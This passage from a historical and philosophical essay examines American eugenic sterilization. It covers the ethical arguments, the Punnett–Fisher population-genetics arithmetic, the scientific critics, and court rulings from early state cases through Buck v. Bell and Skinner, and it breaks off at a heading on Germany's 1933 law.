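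The committee had heard arguments of this kind. The American Constitution forbids cruel and unusual punishments even if they deter crime, and Louis Marshall, one of the committee's legal advisers, gave cutting off a kleptomaniac's hand as a clear example. He did not consider vasectomy comparable. He understood it to be painless and thought public welfare would give strong reasons for using it on confirmed criminals. But he worried that it might also be used on offenders who could still reform, and thought that for them it came close to being cruel and unusual. He insisted that only the sentencing court could order it, after a conviction and a hearing. Catholic opponents went further and called the surgery mutilation.

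Laughlin found a way round Marshall's limit. In his 1922 model law, reprinted in Wellerstein's *Harry Laughlin's "Model Eugenical Sterilization Law"*, the state's motive is "purely eugenic", with "absolutely no punitive element". Because the operation was not a punishment, the person did not need to have done anything wrong. The law provided for a lawyer and, on request, a jury, but the jury would decide only whether the person was likely to have "socially inadequate" children, not whether that was a good enough reason to operate. The inadequate classes included epileptics, and Laughlin himself had epilepsy. A State Eugenicist, trained in heredity, would bring the cases and could make arrests, so one official would hold both the expertise and much of the power to act on it.

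Some philosophers still reject the constraint. In a 2020 online discussion of Buchanan's *Institutions, Beliefs and Ethics*, Stephen Kershnar defended sterilizing people with severe cognitive disabilities and argued that bodily integrity has no value in itself. He pointed out that surgeons remove tonsils and wisdom teeth, and that doctors treat people who cannot consent. He regarded interference with an autonomous person's liberty as a significant drawback, to be weighed against other drawbacks. Another participant replied that sterilization damages a healthy body to prevent the birth of a child who might also be healthy.

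Kershnar's examples are not fully comparable to eugenic operations, which are done for other people's good. Patients have their wisdom teeth out for their own benefit, and doctors treating someone who cannot consent are supposed to act for that person's good. But Kershnar is right that a rule about capable adults does not settle how to treat everyone else. This gap mattered a great deal in practice, because a diagnosis of feeblemindedness could remove a person from the protected group. According to one participant's summary, Buchanan argues that people in the eugenic era did take rights into account, but discounted them for bad reasons supplied by bogus experts.

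Most defenders of constraints also allow exceptions for emergencies, and few object to quarantine in a deadly epidemic. When Laughlin wrote of a "social menace", he was claiming that such an emergency existed, and a legislator who wanted to check that claim would have had to ask the same experts.

### Who gets the total?

The philosopher John Rawls gave a reason not to add people's interests into a single sum. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argued that utilitarianism, which judges policies by the total welfare they produce, "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". One person can sensibly accept a painful operation now to avoid a worse illness later, because the same person suffers the pain and enjoys the benefit. A utilitarian applies that reasoning to a whole society as if it were one person. But in the example, the woman loses 100 units and gets nothing back, and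 no single person receives the 1,000 units gained, which are spread over a million people who each get 0.001.

This cannot rule out every policy that burdens one person for the sake of others, since that would rule out taxes. Rawls addressed the problem by giving certain basic liberties, including the integrity of the person, priority over gains in total welfare. He still accepted part of the eugenic objective. In the same book he wrote that a society should try to prevent the spread of serious genetic defects, but only by measures consistent with principles that people would accept in advance, without knowing their place in society.

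Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, can reply that the eugenicists miscalculated by leaving out most of the victims' suffering and the chance that they were wrong. If the operation has a probability p of bringing its promised gain of 1,000 units, its expected gain is 1,000 × p, so p must be 10% just to match the woman's 100 units of harm. Suppose also that 10,000 other people fear that they will be next, and that this fear harms each of them by 0.05 units. The total harm is then 600 units, and p must exceed 60%. A consequentialist who put the chance at 30% would reject the operation, because its expected gain would be only 300 units.

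The risk of error is also worse than these figures suggest. If doctors misdiagnose patients independently, some of the mistakes may cancel out, but doctors who apply a false theory of heredity make the same mistake in every case. Under Laughlin's schedule, they would have repeated it in 15 million operations that surgeons could rarely undo.

This reply is a strong criticism of what eugenicists actually did, but a weaker protection for patients. If p rises to 95%, the expected gain is 950 units against 600, and the corrected sum would justify forcing the operation on the woman. Many consequentialists would still refuse, arguing that officials who may override consent whenever they feel sure will do so too often, so a firm rule has better results in the long run. Van Wagenen's three uses of "doubtless" are decent evidence for that view. But this case for the rule depends on officials being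 unreliable judges, so it weakens as their predictions improve. For someone who accepts Rawls's objection, the woman's refusal would count just as much even if the prediction were certain.

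## Were the eugenicists' calculations right by their own standards?

Laughlin promised to eliminate the lowest tenth of Americans in about 65 years. Whether sterilization could do this is partly a matter of arithmetic, which geneticists had the means to work out from 1908. The calculation here assumes that eugenicists were right about everything disputed so far: feeblemindedness is a single trait, one recessive gene causes it, and officials can recognize everyone who has it. It gives the rate at which the trait would disappear if none of those people ever had a child.

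### Where a recessive gene hides

Everyone has two copies of the gene, and each copy is either the ordinary version, *A*, or the version that causes the trait, *a*. Because the trait is recessive, it appears only in people with two copies of *a*. People with one of each are carriers.

Let q be the share of the gene's copies in the population that are a, and p = 1 − q the share that are A. If people choose partners without regard to this gene, a child's two copies are like two independent draws from one pool. The share of children with the trait is then q², the share of carriers is 2pq, and the share with two ordinary copies is p². G. H. Hardy and Wilhelm Weinberg worked out these proportions separately, and they are now called the Hardy-Weinberg proportions. According to *Century of Hardy-Weinberg Equilibrium*, they hold exactly only in an indefinitely large population with random mating,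 generations that don't overlap, and no mutation or selection.

For a trait that 1% of people have, q² = 0.01, so q = 0.1. Carriers make up 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the population. In a typical group of 100 people, one person has the trait and two copies of a, and 18 carriers have one copy each. Sterilizing the one person therefore affects only two of the 20 copies, because the other 18 are in carriers, who don't show the trait.

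If nobody with the trait has children, the next generation's parents are all carriers or people with two ordinary copies. Half of what the carriers pass on is a, so the new share is

q₁ = pq₀ / (p² + 2pq₀) = q₀ / (1 + q₀)

Turning this upside down gives 1/q₁ = 1/q₀ + 1. Each generation of complete sterilization adds exactly one to 1/q, so after n generations

qₙ = q₀ / (1 + n·q₀)

If 1% of people have the trait, 1/q starts at 10. For that share to fall to one person in 1,000, 1/q has to reach 31.6, which takes 22 generations.

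| People with the trait | 1/q | Generations of complete sterilization | Years, at 25 per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 31.6 | 22 | 550 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 90 | 2,250 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 316.2 | about 306 | about 7,650 |

Progress slows as the gene becomes rarer because a larger share of its copies is in carriers, who don't have the trait. When one person in 10,000 has the trait, 99% of the copies are in carriers.

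The formula assumes that officials find all affected people before they have children, that carriers have as many children as anyone else, and that no new copies arrive through mutation or migration. Missed cases and mutations would make the real result worse for the eugenicists. But the formula also assumes random mating, which may be unfair to them.

Laughlin's 65 years is two or three generations. If one recessive gene had been responsible for his whole lowest tenth, sterilizing everyone with the trait in each generation would have left 3.8% of the population with it after two generations and 2.6% after three. He also meant to sterilize some unaffected relatives, which would have sped up the decline, but he planned to sterilize less than 1% of the population every five years.

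### Punnett's 8,000 years and Fisher's 17%

Reginald Punnett, a Cambridge geneticist, published this calculation in 1917 after consulting Hardy. *Defective data* (Aylward and McGuire, 2025) gives his results for three successive tenfold reductions, starting from 1%, as 22, 68 and 216 generations, which add up to the 306 in the table. Punnett also calculated that reducing feeblemindedness from an estimated three people in 1,000 to one in 100,000 would take more than 250 generations, or about 8,000 years.

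Opponents of sterilization were delighted and quoted Punnett in pamphlets and at a British Medical Association debate in 1923. But Punnett was a eugenicist and had not meant to help them. As Aylward and colleagues show, he concluded that if eliminating the feebleminded themselves was too slow, eugenicists would have to find another method. He proposed identifying carriers, who had nothing wrong with them, and restricting their reproduction too. At three cases per 1,000, carriers are about 10% of the population, more than 30 for every person with the trait.

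Other biologists also wanted to look for carriers. *The Biology of Stupidity* (Barker, 1989) reports that a zoology professor at Michigan was still suggesting in 1938 that investigators check the family histories of would-be immigrants before they sailed. Barker also points out that if feeblemindedness is recessive, Martin Kallikak must have been a carrier, because he had a feebleminded son. He had seven children with his respectable wife, each with an even chance of inheriting the gene, so the chance that none of them inherited it was one in 128. By Goddard's own theory, the "good" side of the family almost certainly carried the defect too.

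Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics and a eugenicist since his student days, replied to Punnett in 1924. He accepted the arithmetic, but he calculated how much the trait would fall in each generation, whereas Punnett had counted the generations needed for each tenfold reduction. If 1% of the population has the trait at the start, the first generation leaves 1/1.1² = 82.6% of the cases, a reduction of 17.4%. In a population of a million, the number of people with the trait would fall from 10,000 to 8,264. After three generations the reduction would be 41%.

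Fisher was right that the earliest reductions are the largest, and someone who wanted fewer cases soon, rather than complete elimination, could reasonably prefer his way of counting. But the 17.4% figure assumes a starting frequency of 1%. The same formula gives a first reduction of only 10% if the starting frequency is Punnett's three per 1,000.

Fisher's other objection was that people do not marry at random. If people with the trait tend to have children with each other, more copies of the gene end up in affected people, so sterilizing them would stop more copies from being passed on. This reasoning is correct, and the effect could have been large. But Fisher took his evidence for such marriages from Goddard's family studies. Ten years later he was the only geneticist on a British government committee that rejected those studies as "unscientific". The committee called Goddard's instructions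 "so tendentious" that his fieldworkers naturally found what he had told them to look for.

A simple way to check the 17% is to count how many affected people have an affected parent. In Fisher's calculation, each copy of the gene that an affected child inherits has a one in ten chance of coming from an affected parent, so 1 − 0.9² = 19% of affected people should have at least one affected parent. Alfred Tredgold, a psychiatrist who had spent years with such families, put the proportion with officially certified parents at about 5% and called Fisher's figure an "absurdity". Frank Gill, who ran an institution in Lancashire, also reported that very few of the parents of one institution's 2,500 residents could have been certified, and that most were "decent self-supporting members of the community".

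Some affected parents had probably escaped certification, so the 5% figure alone does not refute the genetics. But Tredgold's figure is the better guide for the policy, because a law that applied to certified people would also have missed the uncertified parents. The Eugenics Society was also campaigning for voluntary sterilization, and *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher* (Bodmer, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) documents Fisher's active support for that policy. His 17% figure, however, depended on every affected person taking part.

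The society still used the figure heavily in 1930. Its president, Bernard Mallet, asked Fisher for a longer pamphlet to impress doctors, "something technical and rather difficult to understand", perhaps with "a mathematical formula or two". That autumn Fisher noticed that his colleagues had become afraid to mention the figure. The society's general secretary had learned that Fisher meant it only as an academic correction to Punnett. She could not get him to say what reduction was achievable in practice. The society left the figure out of the next edition of its pamphlet but went ahead with its bill.

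### A test that is right 95% of the time

So far the calculations have assumed that officials sterilize the right people. Suppose instead that they rely on a test that detects 95% of people with the trait and clears 95% of people without it. They give it to a million people, of whom 1%, or 10,000, have the trait. The test correctly labels 9,500 of them as having the trait, but it also wrongly labels 5% of the other 990,000, which is 49,500 people. Only 16% of the 59,000 people labeled actually have the trait.

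If surgeons then operated on all 59,000, the recessive model implies about 1,650 fewer cases per million in the next generation. That is 36 operations for each case avoided, and 30 of those would be on people who never had the trait.

A eugenicist could object that nobody gave the test to a million people. Superintendents examined patients already referred to them, and the trait would be much more common in that group. If half of 1,000 referred patients have it, the same test labels 475 correctly and only 25 wrongly. This objection is fair for a small programme inside institutions. But Van Wagenen's committee was worried about ten million people outside institutions whom it considered defective or borderline, and finding them would have meant testing the general population.

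An independent second opinion on each of the 59,000 would cut the wrong labels to 2,475 and keep 9,025 of the correct ones. But doctors who shared a false theory of heredity would not have given independent opinions.

Even this is generous to the eugenicists, because nobody can measure a test's accuracy without defining what it should detect. K. L. Kenrick, a British writer, complained in 1914 that "feeblemindedness" was too vague to mean anything. The geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan made the same point in 1925 and called it "extravagant" to claim a single gene for a condition whose boundaries nobody could define.

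### What the critics found

The Legacies of Eugenics project's *Heron (1913) Mendelism and the Problem of Mental Defect* summarizes the first detailed attack, a 62-page pamphlet from London by David Heron, who worked in Pearson's laboratory. Heron accused the Record Office, and Davenport in particular, of harming eugenics through "fallacious methods of reasoning". Pearson and a colleague followed with two more papers in 1914.

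*Eugenics and Modern Biology* (Allen, 2011) lists the faults that Heron found. Case descriptions did not match the tables. The Americans claimed Mendelian ratios that their own figures did not show. They also described carriers as normal in some places and as halfway to feebleminded in others. This is especially serious because a researcher who can move carriers between categories can make almost any family fit Mendelian ratios. Heron also objected to their one-sided search for feebleminded ancestors.

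Pearson's laboratory had been quarrelling with Mendelians for years, so an American could dismiss Heron's criticisms as partisan. Allen thinks the quarrel may have influenced Heron's judgement, but that Heron was attacking careless claims more than Mendel's laws. Heron said he feared such work would put eugenics "entirely outside the pale of true science".

Davenport's later papers contain better examples for the critics. In 1916 he published pedigrees that seemed to show the inheritance of pellagra, a disease caused by a lack of niacin in the diet. It runs in families because they eat the same food. In 1919 he attributed the love of the sea he had found in naval officers' families to a sex-linked recessive trait. A method that makes a vitamin deficiency look inherited provides very little evidence that poverty or drunkenness is inherited.

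Thomas Hunt Morgan applied this reasoning to the famous "degenerate" families in *Evolution and Genetics* (1925). He argued that they had lived in conditions that might have ruined an average family, and that much of their misconduct could therefore be "communicated rather than inherited". He thought social reform might work faster than selective breeding, and later compared the choice to fighting cholera, where people could in principle breed for resistance but cleaning up the environment was quicker.

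Herbert Jennings, a geneticist at Johns Hopkins University, attacked the idea that each trait has its own gene. In a 1924 article based partly on testimony he had written for Congress to counter Laughlin, he argued that the same set of genes can produce very different people under different conditions. Geneticists also knew by then that many genes can affect one trait. If Jennings was right, the formula for a single recessive gene did not describe feeblemindedness, and neither Punnett's 8,000 years nor Fisher's 17% was a valid forecast.

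The British psychiatrist Lionel Penrose later supplied much of the evidence. His survey of 1,280 cases of "mental defect", published in 1938, found many causes, some hereditary and some not. He used statistical methods that Fisher had invented partly to support eugenics. Penrose argued that a slight improvement in living conditions over one generation could outweigh any effect of changing who had children.

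Laughlin's statistics on immigrants and crime had more basic flaws. He compared each nationality's share of prison inmates with its share of the general population, and concluded that southern and eastern Europeans had a greater hereditary tendency to crime. Joseph Gilman, who taught at the University of Pittsburgh's business school, explained in 1924 what was wrong with the comparison. Prisoners were mostly young men, and so were many recent immigrants, but Laughlin had not adjusted for age or sex. He had compared 1921 prison figures with the 1910 census, which was taken before many of the immigrants had arrived. Prisons in the northeast, where European immigrants were concentrated, had also answered his questionnaire more often than prisons elsewhere. Laughlin had noticed the gap in dates and defended it by arguing that new arrivals take time to end up in prison.

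In 1936 a committee of American neurologists led by Abraham Myerson reviewed the case for eugenic sterilization. It found no single hereditary trait behind the various psychoses, and judged much of the earlier research "entirely invalid", including work by Davenport and the Cold Spring Harbor group. By then, American states had been passing sterilization laws for almost thirty years.

### Why the criticism took so long to matter

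Much of the early criticism was private. Thomas Hunt Morgan resigned from a committee of the American Breeders' Association in 1915 because it was claiming more than it could justify, but did so in a letter to Davenport. A Harvard thesis on the two men, by a different Morgan, quotes the geneticist complaining that January about "reckless statements" in the *Journal of Heredity*. A legislator who read the journal would not have known that one of the country's best geneticists thought this. Allen finds little published criticism before about 1925, and most of it appeared in academic journals. He suggests that more geneticists spoke up later because the immigration debates and *Buck v. Bell* had shown them what politicians were doing with eugenic claims.

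The critics also agreed with much of what they criticized. Heron wanted better eugenics, and Punnett wanted a faster method. William Bateson, who refused to join the eugenicists, still told a scientific meeting in 1914 that "the definitely feeble-minded we may with propriety restrain". According to the Eugenics Archive's *Criticism of Eugenics*, most geneticists still believed that affected people should not be allowed to have children, even though the Hardy-Weinberg calculation showed how little difference this would make. A politician who consulted them might have heard serious doubts about the research, but they would probably still have told him that the feebleminded should not have children.

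When critics found a mistake in a calculation, eugenicists could correct it and carry on. Fisher replied to Punnett with more sophisticated genetics, and sterilization looked more promising afterwards. This is partly why Aylward and colleagues reject the comforting story, which Diane Paul describes as once conventional, that eugenics collapsed because geneticists learned more about heredity. A few people did change their minds, including Goddard, who eventually withdrew his strongest claims about the inheritance of mental ability. Davenport and Laughlin hardly changed their views. In his 1928 article on crime, Davenport conceded that environment and heredity both matter but then discussed only heredity.

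Scientific societies were reluctant to get involved. In 1934 E. C. Richardson, a rabbit breeder who belonged to Britain's Genetical Society, proposed that its committee be free to comment publicly on scientific claims about heredity in the press. He had in mind a Nazi official's definition of a Jew by percentage of "Jewish blood". J. B. S. Haldane, the society's president, had publicly condemned Nazism but thought the harm of splitting the society would outweigh the good of a protest. The members voted the proposal down ten to five.

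The criticism probably had the most effect on the people who paid for the research. In 1923 John Merriam, the president of the Carnegie Institution, asked Thomas Hunt Morgan and other geneticists about the work at Cold Spring Harbor, and they told him that most of it was second-rate or worse. In 1930 he sent a committee to the Record Office, and it criticized the office's reliance on fieldworkers' subjective judgements. A second, harsher review later in the decade found that researchers had made very little use of the records, and that staff spent much of their time on a "futile system" for indexing them.

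Davenport had retired by then and Laughlin was ill, so it is hard to say how much the reviews influenced the decision to end the Record Office's funding. Allen thinks they must have had some influence. The funding ended on 31 December 1939, 26 years after Heron's pamphlet and 16 years after Merriam first heard that the work was poor. The state sterilization laws did not depend on the office's money, and surgeons in Utah were still sterilizing people under one in 1974.

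## Why did American courts approve forced sterilization?

American judges could have stopped sterilization regardless of what geneticists thought of it, and for about ten years they mostly did. State judges struck down at least seven of the nine early sterilization laws that came before them, according to a Michigan Bar Journal article, *Haynes v Lapeer Circuit Judge* (2009). But most of the judges had raised objections that legislators could meet by drafting a better law.

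New Jersey's sterilization law was the first that a court declared unconstitutional, according to the University of Vermont. A state board had ordered an operation on Alice Smith's Fallopian tubes because she had epilepsy. In *Smith v. Board of Examiners of Feeble-Minded* (1913), the New Jersey Supreme Court set the order aside because the law covered only people in institutions, which denied them equal protection under the Fourteenth Amendment. Judge Garrison also asked whether a government may try to improve society by sterilizing people who have broken no law, but the court left that question open. He warned that legislators might find many other people undesirable, and that "it would be difficult to assign a legal limit" to such a power.

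A New York court heard much more evidence. *Osborn v. Thomson* (Rudd, 1918) describes how a state board chose Frank Osborn, a 22-year-old asylum inmate, for a vasectomy after a "somewhat superficial examination". Two of the board's three members testified that they had never performed the operation, and one of them had never seen it. The asylum's superintendent knew of no patient among his 1,300 whom it would be desirable to sterilize, and he said Osborn would need just as much supervision after the vasectomy.

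Even leading eugenicists testified against forcing the operation on patients. Charles Davenport preferred to keep the sexes apart. Bleecker Van Wagenen, whose committee had listed the ten remedies, said that forced operations had harmed patients psychologically and that he would recommend surgery only for people who consented. Rudd relied on this evidence to reverse the board's decision, and he also struck down the law. In New York it was a crime to sterilize a man like Osborn at home without a medical reason, but the board could sterilize him in an asylum against his will.

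Michigan's Supreme Court also relied on equal protection in 1918, objecting that the state's law "carves a class out of a class". In 1921, Indiana's highest court instead struck down the state's 1907 law for denying people due process, a fair procedure before the state takes away something important (Teaching American History's *Judgment on Eugenics Law*).

A legislature could answer the due process objection by adding a hearing, and the equal protection objection by making more people liable to surgery. Michigan did the latter in 1923 with a law that also covered feebleminded people outside institutions. The state's Supreme Court upheld most of it in 1925, by five votes to three. Chief Justice McDonald wrote that biology had "definitely demonstrated" that feeblemindedness was hereditary, and another judge joined him "with reluctance" because he thought the legislature should get the benefit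 of the doubt. Justice Wiest, dissenting, argued that people had a right, older than any constitution, to keep their reproductive organs intact. The legislature could not have met that objection by redrafting the law, because the right limited what the state could do to anyone.

### Virginia drafts a law for the courts

Albert Priddy, the superintendent of the Virginia State Colony for Epileptics and Feebleminded, wanted a law that would protect him from lawsuits by his patients. *Three Generations, No Imbeciles* (Lombardo, 1985) reconstructs the story from private letters and the Colony's minutes. From 1916, Priddy sterilized women, including Willie Mallory and her daughter Jessie, under a law that let him give whatever "moral, medical and surgical treatment" he and his board thought proper. By Willie Mallory's account, a doctor at her commitment examination asked her whether a picture showed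 a dog or a lady, then said he could not "get that woman in". A probation officer suggested writing that she was "unable to control her nerves".

Mallory sued Priddy for $5,000. Priddy claimed the operation was medically necessary, and the jury believed him, but the judge reportedly warned him to stop sterilizing patients until the law changed. When Mallory's husband wrote to demand another daughter back, Priddy threatened to have him arrested.

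Priddy turned to Aubrey Strode, a lawyer and state senator who had sponsored the bill that founded the Colony. Strode reported that courts kept rejecting sterilization laws, and he and Priddy dropped the idea for a while. By 1923 Virginia was short of money, and its governor and hospital board wanted to release patients without the risk that they would have children. Strode then wrote a bill using parts of Harry Laughlin's model law, and it passed in March 1924 with two votes against it.

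Teaching American History's *Buck v. Bell*, which reprints the Supreme Court's opinion, contains the steps that Strode's law required:

1. The superintendent petitioned the institution's board, giving his reasons under oath.
2. The patient received notice of a hearing, as did a guardian, whom a court appointed if necessary.
3. The patient could attend the hearing, and the board had to keep a written record of the evidence.
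4. Either side could appeal to the county court, which could hear new evidence.
5. Either side could then ask Virginia's highest court to review the case on the trial record.

Strode told the Colony's board that the risk of losing on due process was now "negligible". He was more worried about equal protection, because the law still covered only people in institutions. He advised the board not to operate on anyone until the courts had ruled, and the board agreed to pay for a test case.

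### Carrie Buck's case

Priddy chose Carrie Buck, who was 18. She had lived with foster parents, the Dobbses, since she was three or four, and became pregnant in the summer of 1923. By her account, their nephew had raped her. The Dobbses asked a court to commit her as feebleminded, and she arrived at the Colony in June 1924, just over two months after giving birth to her daughter, Vivian. Carrie's mother, Emma, was already there, so Priddy could present three generations of supposed defectives.

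At the board's hearing that September, Priddy called Buck feebleminded and a "moral delinquent". Strode asked Buck whether she had anything to say, and she answered, "No sir, I have not, it is up to my people." The board ordered the operation and told her guardian, Robert Shelton, to hire "some competent lawyer" to appeal the order.

Shelton hired Irving Whitehead, Strode's friend since boyhood. Whitehead had sat on the Colony's first board, where he regularly proposed approving Priddy's sterilizations, including those of the Mallorys. The Colony had just named a building after him. It also paid his fees, which eventually came to more than $1,000.

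At the trial in November 1924, Strode called eight local witnesses, many of whom did not know Buck. One teacher, asked about a boy who was supposedly a relative, said, "I don't know anything about Carrie Buck", and described the boy as "a dull child, but a normal child" (DocsTeach's *Testimony of Virginia Landis*). A social worker said that Vivian, then about seven months old, had a look that was "not quite normal".

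Laughlin gave his opinion in a written deposition without ever having met Buck. He took his facts from Priddy, who called her family "shiftless, ignorant, and worthless" and counted them among the South's "anti-social whites", but admitted that it was "impossible to get intelligent and satisfactory data" about them. Laughlin assumed that Priddy's facts were true and concluded that the chance of a non-hereditary cause was "exceptionally remote". He argued that heredity must be to blame because Buck had reached only the sixth grade despite growing up in a better home. But she had been at school for only five years, so she had moved up about a grade a year, and a teacher had written "very good" about her behaviour and lessons.

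Whitehead did not call that teacher or any other witness. He could have asked members of Buck's church about her character, or questioned the Dobbses about the pregnancy and their contradictory statements. Encyclopedia Virginia's *Buck v. Bell (1927)* adds that he conceded disputed facts and sometimes seemed to be testifying for sterilization himself.

The county court upheld the order in 1925, and Virginia's highest court did the same that November. Strode had submitted 44 pages to the higher court, and Whitehead, Buck's lawyer, had submitted eight. In December the two lawyers appeared together before the Colony's board, although the board was Buck's opponent in the case. According to the minutes, they advised the board that the case was in "admirable shape to go to the court of last resort".

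On 2 May 1927 the US Supreme Court ruled against Buck by eight votes to one. Pierce Butler, a Catholic, dissented without giving reasons. In a majority opinion of a few paragraphs, Oliver Wendell Holmes praised the procedure and found that Virginia had followed it scrupulously. To decide whether there were grounds to sterilize Buck, he relied on the legislature's declarations and the trial court's findings. "Three generations of imbeciles are enough," he concluded. Even Priddy had classed Carrie and Emma Buck as "morons", a higher grade than "imbeciles".

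Whitehead asked for a rehearing and only then told the Court that competent medical authorities disputed the benefits of sterilization. The justices refused, and the Colony's new superintendent, John Bell, sterilized Buck that October. She later married, sang in a church choir and read avidly. Vivian made her school's honour roll before dying at eight.

### The vaccination analogy

Holmes gave two arguments for Virginia's power to sterilize. He argued that a country can ask its best citizens to die for the public welfare, so it can ask smaller sacrifices of people who "sap the strength of the State". He also argued that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was "broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes", citing *Jacobson v. Massachusetts*, a 1905 decision that upheld a smallpox vaccination law. Laughlin had suggested the comparison with vaccination in a 1922 book, and Strode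 had used it too.

Anyone who thinks the state may never compel a medical procedure for other people's benefit must also reject compulsory vaccination. Many critics of *Buck* would not want to, so they need to answer the vaccination argument by showing that sterilization differs in relevant ways.

Sterilization did more harm than vaccination. Vaccination usually means a sore arm, though the smallpox vaccine occasionally caused serious illness. Sterilizing a woman required opening her abdomen and, if it succeeded, left her unable to have children. A person who refused vaccination under the Massachusetts law faced a five-dollar fine, but Buck could not avoid surgery by paying a fine.

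Nobody can undo a vaccination or a sterilization, but few people would have a reason to undo a vaccination. A man loses very little if officials vaccinate him against smallpox he would never have caught, but if they sterilize a woman whose children would have been healthy, they cannot give her those children later.

Doctors had been vaccinating against smallpox for over a century and could compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people in the same outbreak. Virginia's evidence about Buck's future children consisted of Priddy's account of her family, Laughlin's reading of that account, and how a baby looked. A smallpox patient can also infect other people within days, while the harm Virginia wanted to prevent was a generation away.

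Vaccination protects the vaccinated person as well as the neighbours. Virginia claimed that sterilization would also benefit Buck, because she could then leave the Colony, and this is probably the best argument for the analogy with vaccination. But Virginia was the one confining her. After the operation, the Colony sent her to work as a domestic helper and could have taken her back if anyone complained about her behaviour.

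Legislators who vote for universal vaccination must be vaccinated too, but no Virginia legislator was likely to end up in the Colony. Whitehead objected that the law applied unequally, which New Jersey's judges had considered a reason to strike down a similar law. Holmes called such arguments the "usual last resort". He replied that Virginia was sterilizing inmates first and would reach others as its means allowed, especially since releasing sterilized patients would free beds for new ones.

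Derrig (2025), in *Buck v. Bell in the Aftermath of Dobbs v. Jackson*, calls the analogy between compulsory vaccination and forced sterilization absurd. That is a little harsh, because both laws put the public's health ahead of a person's refusal, but the analogy does not justify sterilization. Holmes took from *Jacobson* the general idea that the state may sometimes override a refusal, but left out the facts that made this reasonable for smallpox. An idea that general could justify almost any surgery, as Garrison worried in 1913.

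### Was the procedure or the law at fault?

Historians disagree about what went wrong. In *Putting Buck v. Bell in Scientific and Historical Context*, Larson (2011) argues that American scientists and doctors broadly supported eugenic measures in the 1920s and that judges followed them. On this view, courts should have upheld a validly passed law with a fair procedure, and the failure was that Buck never received the procedure Virginia had promised her. He thinks she would not have been sterilized if she had had a proper defence.

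Lombardo argues that the case was a "friendly suit", which Priddy, Strode and Whitehead arranged to get the law approved. He writes that Whitehead "failed because he intended to fail". The December 1925 minutes are strong evidence for this. Whitehead's brief to the Supreme Court argued that the operation violated Buck's "bodily integrity", but it also conceded that she was feebleminded. This combination suited a test case well because it gave the justices a real legal question and facts that favoured the state.

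Strode's motives are less clear. Cohen, in *Imbeciles*, sees little sign that Strode was a committed eugenicist and notes that his advice to wait delayed Virginia's operations by three years, while other states were sterilizing people with fewer precautions. Strode may have been a careful lawyer who wanted a real ruling, but that does not excuse letting a friend of both his and Priddy's represent Buck.

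Larson and Lombardo agree that Buck had no real defence. Larson thinks one would have saved her but left the law in place, while Lombardo thinks it might have brought down the law and spared thousands of others. The New York case somewhat supports Lombardo's view, since the scientific consensus looked much weaker once a judge had heard witnesses on both sides. But one trial court's ruling is limited evidence, and Michigan's judges approved sterilization in 1925 even though three colleagues argued against them.

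Both accounts suggest that how well safeguards work depends on who carries them out. The board, the county court, Virginia's highest court and the US Supreme Court all approved Buck's operation, but they relied on essentially the same evidence, much of it from Priddy. If four reviewers each had a 30% chance of missing a wrongful order and investigated independently, all four would miss it about 0.8% of the time (0.3⁴). If the last three simply accepted the first one's finding, all four would miss it 30% of the time.

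The guardians' work soon became a formality as well. For at least ten years after the case, Shelton was the only guardian for Colony patients, sometimes representing 25 at one hearing. He did so little that he agreed to take less than the legal fee. Strode, by then a judge, approved some of his appointments as guardian.

Even with better safeguards, a correctly diagnosed patient would have had no defence under Virginia's law, because the board, like the jury in Laughlin's model law, could decide only whether she met the legal test. Nourse (2011), in *Buck v. Bell*, faults the ruling even on the eugenic assumptions of the time, calling it "utterly lawless" because Holmes cited no constitutional text or principle drawn from it. Nourse's reading gives courts a reason to refuse sterilization even when the facts are right, as well as the reason Larson's gives them to check the facts more carefully.

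### After the ruling

Sterilizations rose quickly. Cohen counts 322 in institutions nationwide in 1925 and 2,362 over 1928 and 1929, more than triple the 1925 annual rate. Women made up about 47% of those sterilized through 1927 and 67% over the next five years. Encyclopedia Virginia gives 8,515 operations for 1907 to 1927 and almost 28,000 for the following decade. The Eugenics Archive's figure of about 3,000 by 1924 looks too low, because it would leave about 5,500 operations for the next three years, far more than the 1925 rate would suggest.

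New laws explain some of the increase in sterilizations, but officials also used old laws more often. By 1931, 28 states had sterilization laws. Virginia alone sterilized about 8,300 people between 1927 and 1972, often without telling them what the operation was for.

The Supreme Court considered forced sterilization again in 1942. Oklahoma wanted to sterilize a man named Skinner as a habitual criminal, after one conviction for stealing chickens and two for armed robbery (Constitutional Law Reporter's *Skinner v Oklahoma* (2017)). The law exempted embezzlers, so the state could sterilize a thief who repeatedly stole money but not a clerk who embezzled the same amount as often. Oklahoma had no evidence that only the first kind of dishonesty was hereditary.

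In *Skinner v. Oklahoma ex rel. Williamson* (1942), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the law, relying on equal protection, the argument Holmes had mocked. Derrig writes that the justices found the punishment cruel, but they expressly declined to rule on cruelty or due process. Under equal protection alone, a state could in theory have responded by sterilizing embezzlers too. However, the Court also treated having children as a fundamental right, so judges would have to examine any such law much more strictly than Holmes had examined Virginia's.

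*Skinner* left *Buck* in place. Virginia repealed its sterilization law in 1974, and former patients sued the Colony in 1980. A federal court declined to reconsider whether the old law had been constitutional, because the Supreme Court had already upheld it, and the patients settled with the state in 1985. Later decisions on marriage and contraception make *Buck* hard to reconcile with the rest of constitutional law, but as of June 2025 the Supreme Court had never overruled it. Derrig reports that 31 states and the District of Columbia still allowed some involuntary sterilization in 2022, and that 17 of them allowed it for minors. The usual justification now is that a disabled person could not look after a child, and in various states a parent or guardian can apply to have the person sterilized.

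## How did German doctors and health courts move from sterilization to killing?

From 1934 the German health courts ordered sterilizations, but they never ordered killings. They acted under a published law, with hearings and appeals that looked at least as careful as Virginia's. The killing of patients began in 1939 under a secret letter from Hitler, and no court reviewed it. The two programmes had mostly different victims, but doctors were essential to both, and some of the most senior supported both. Ernst Rüdin, who ran a renowned psychiatric institute in Munich, co-wrote the official commentary on the sterilization law, according to *Kallmann Syndrome*. Czech, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2023), in *The Lancet Commission on medicine, Nazism, and the Holocaust*, count him among the psychiatrists who advocated killing patients they considered incurable.

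### The law of July 1933

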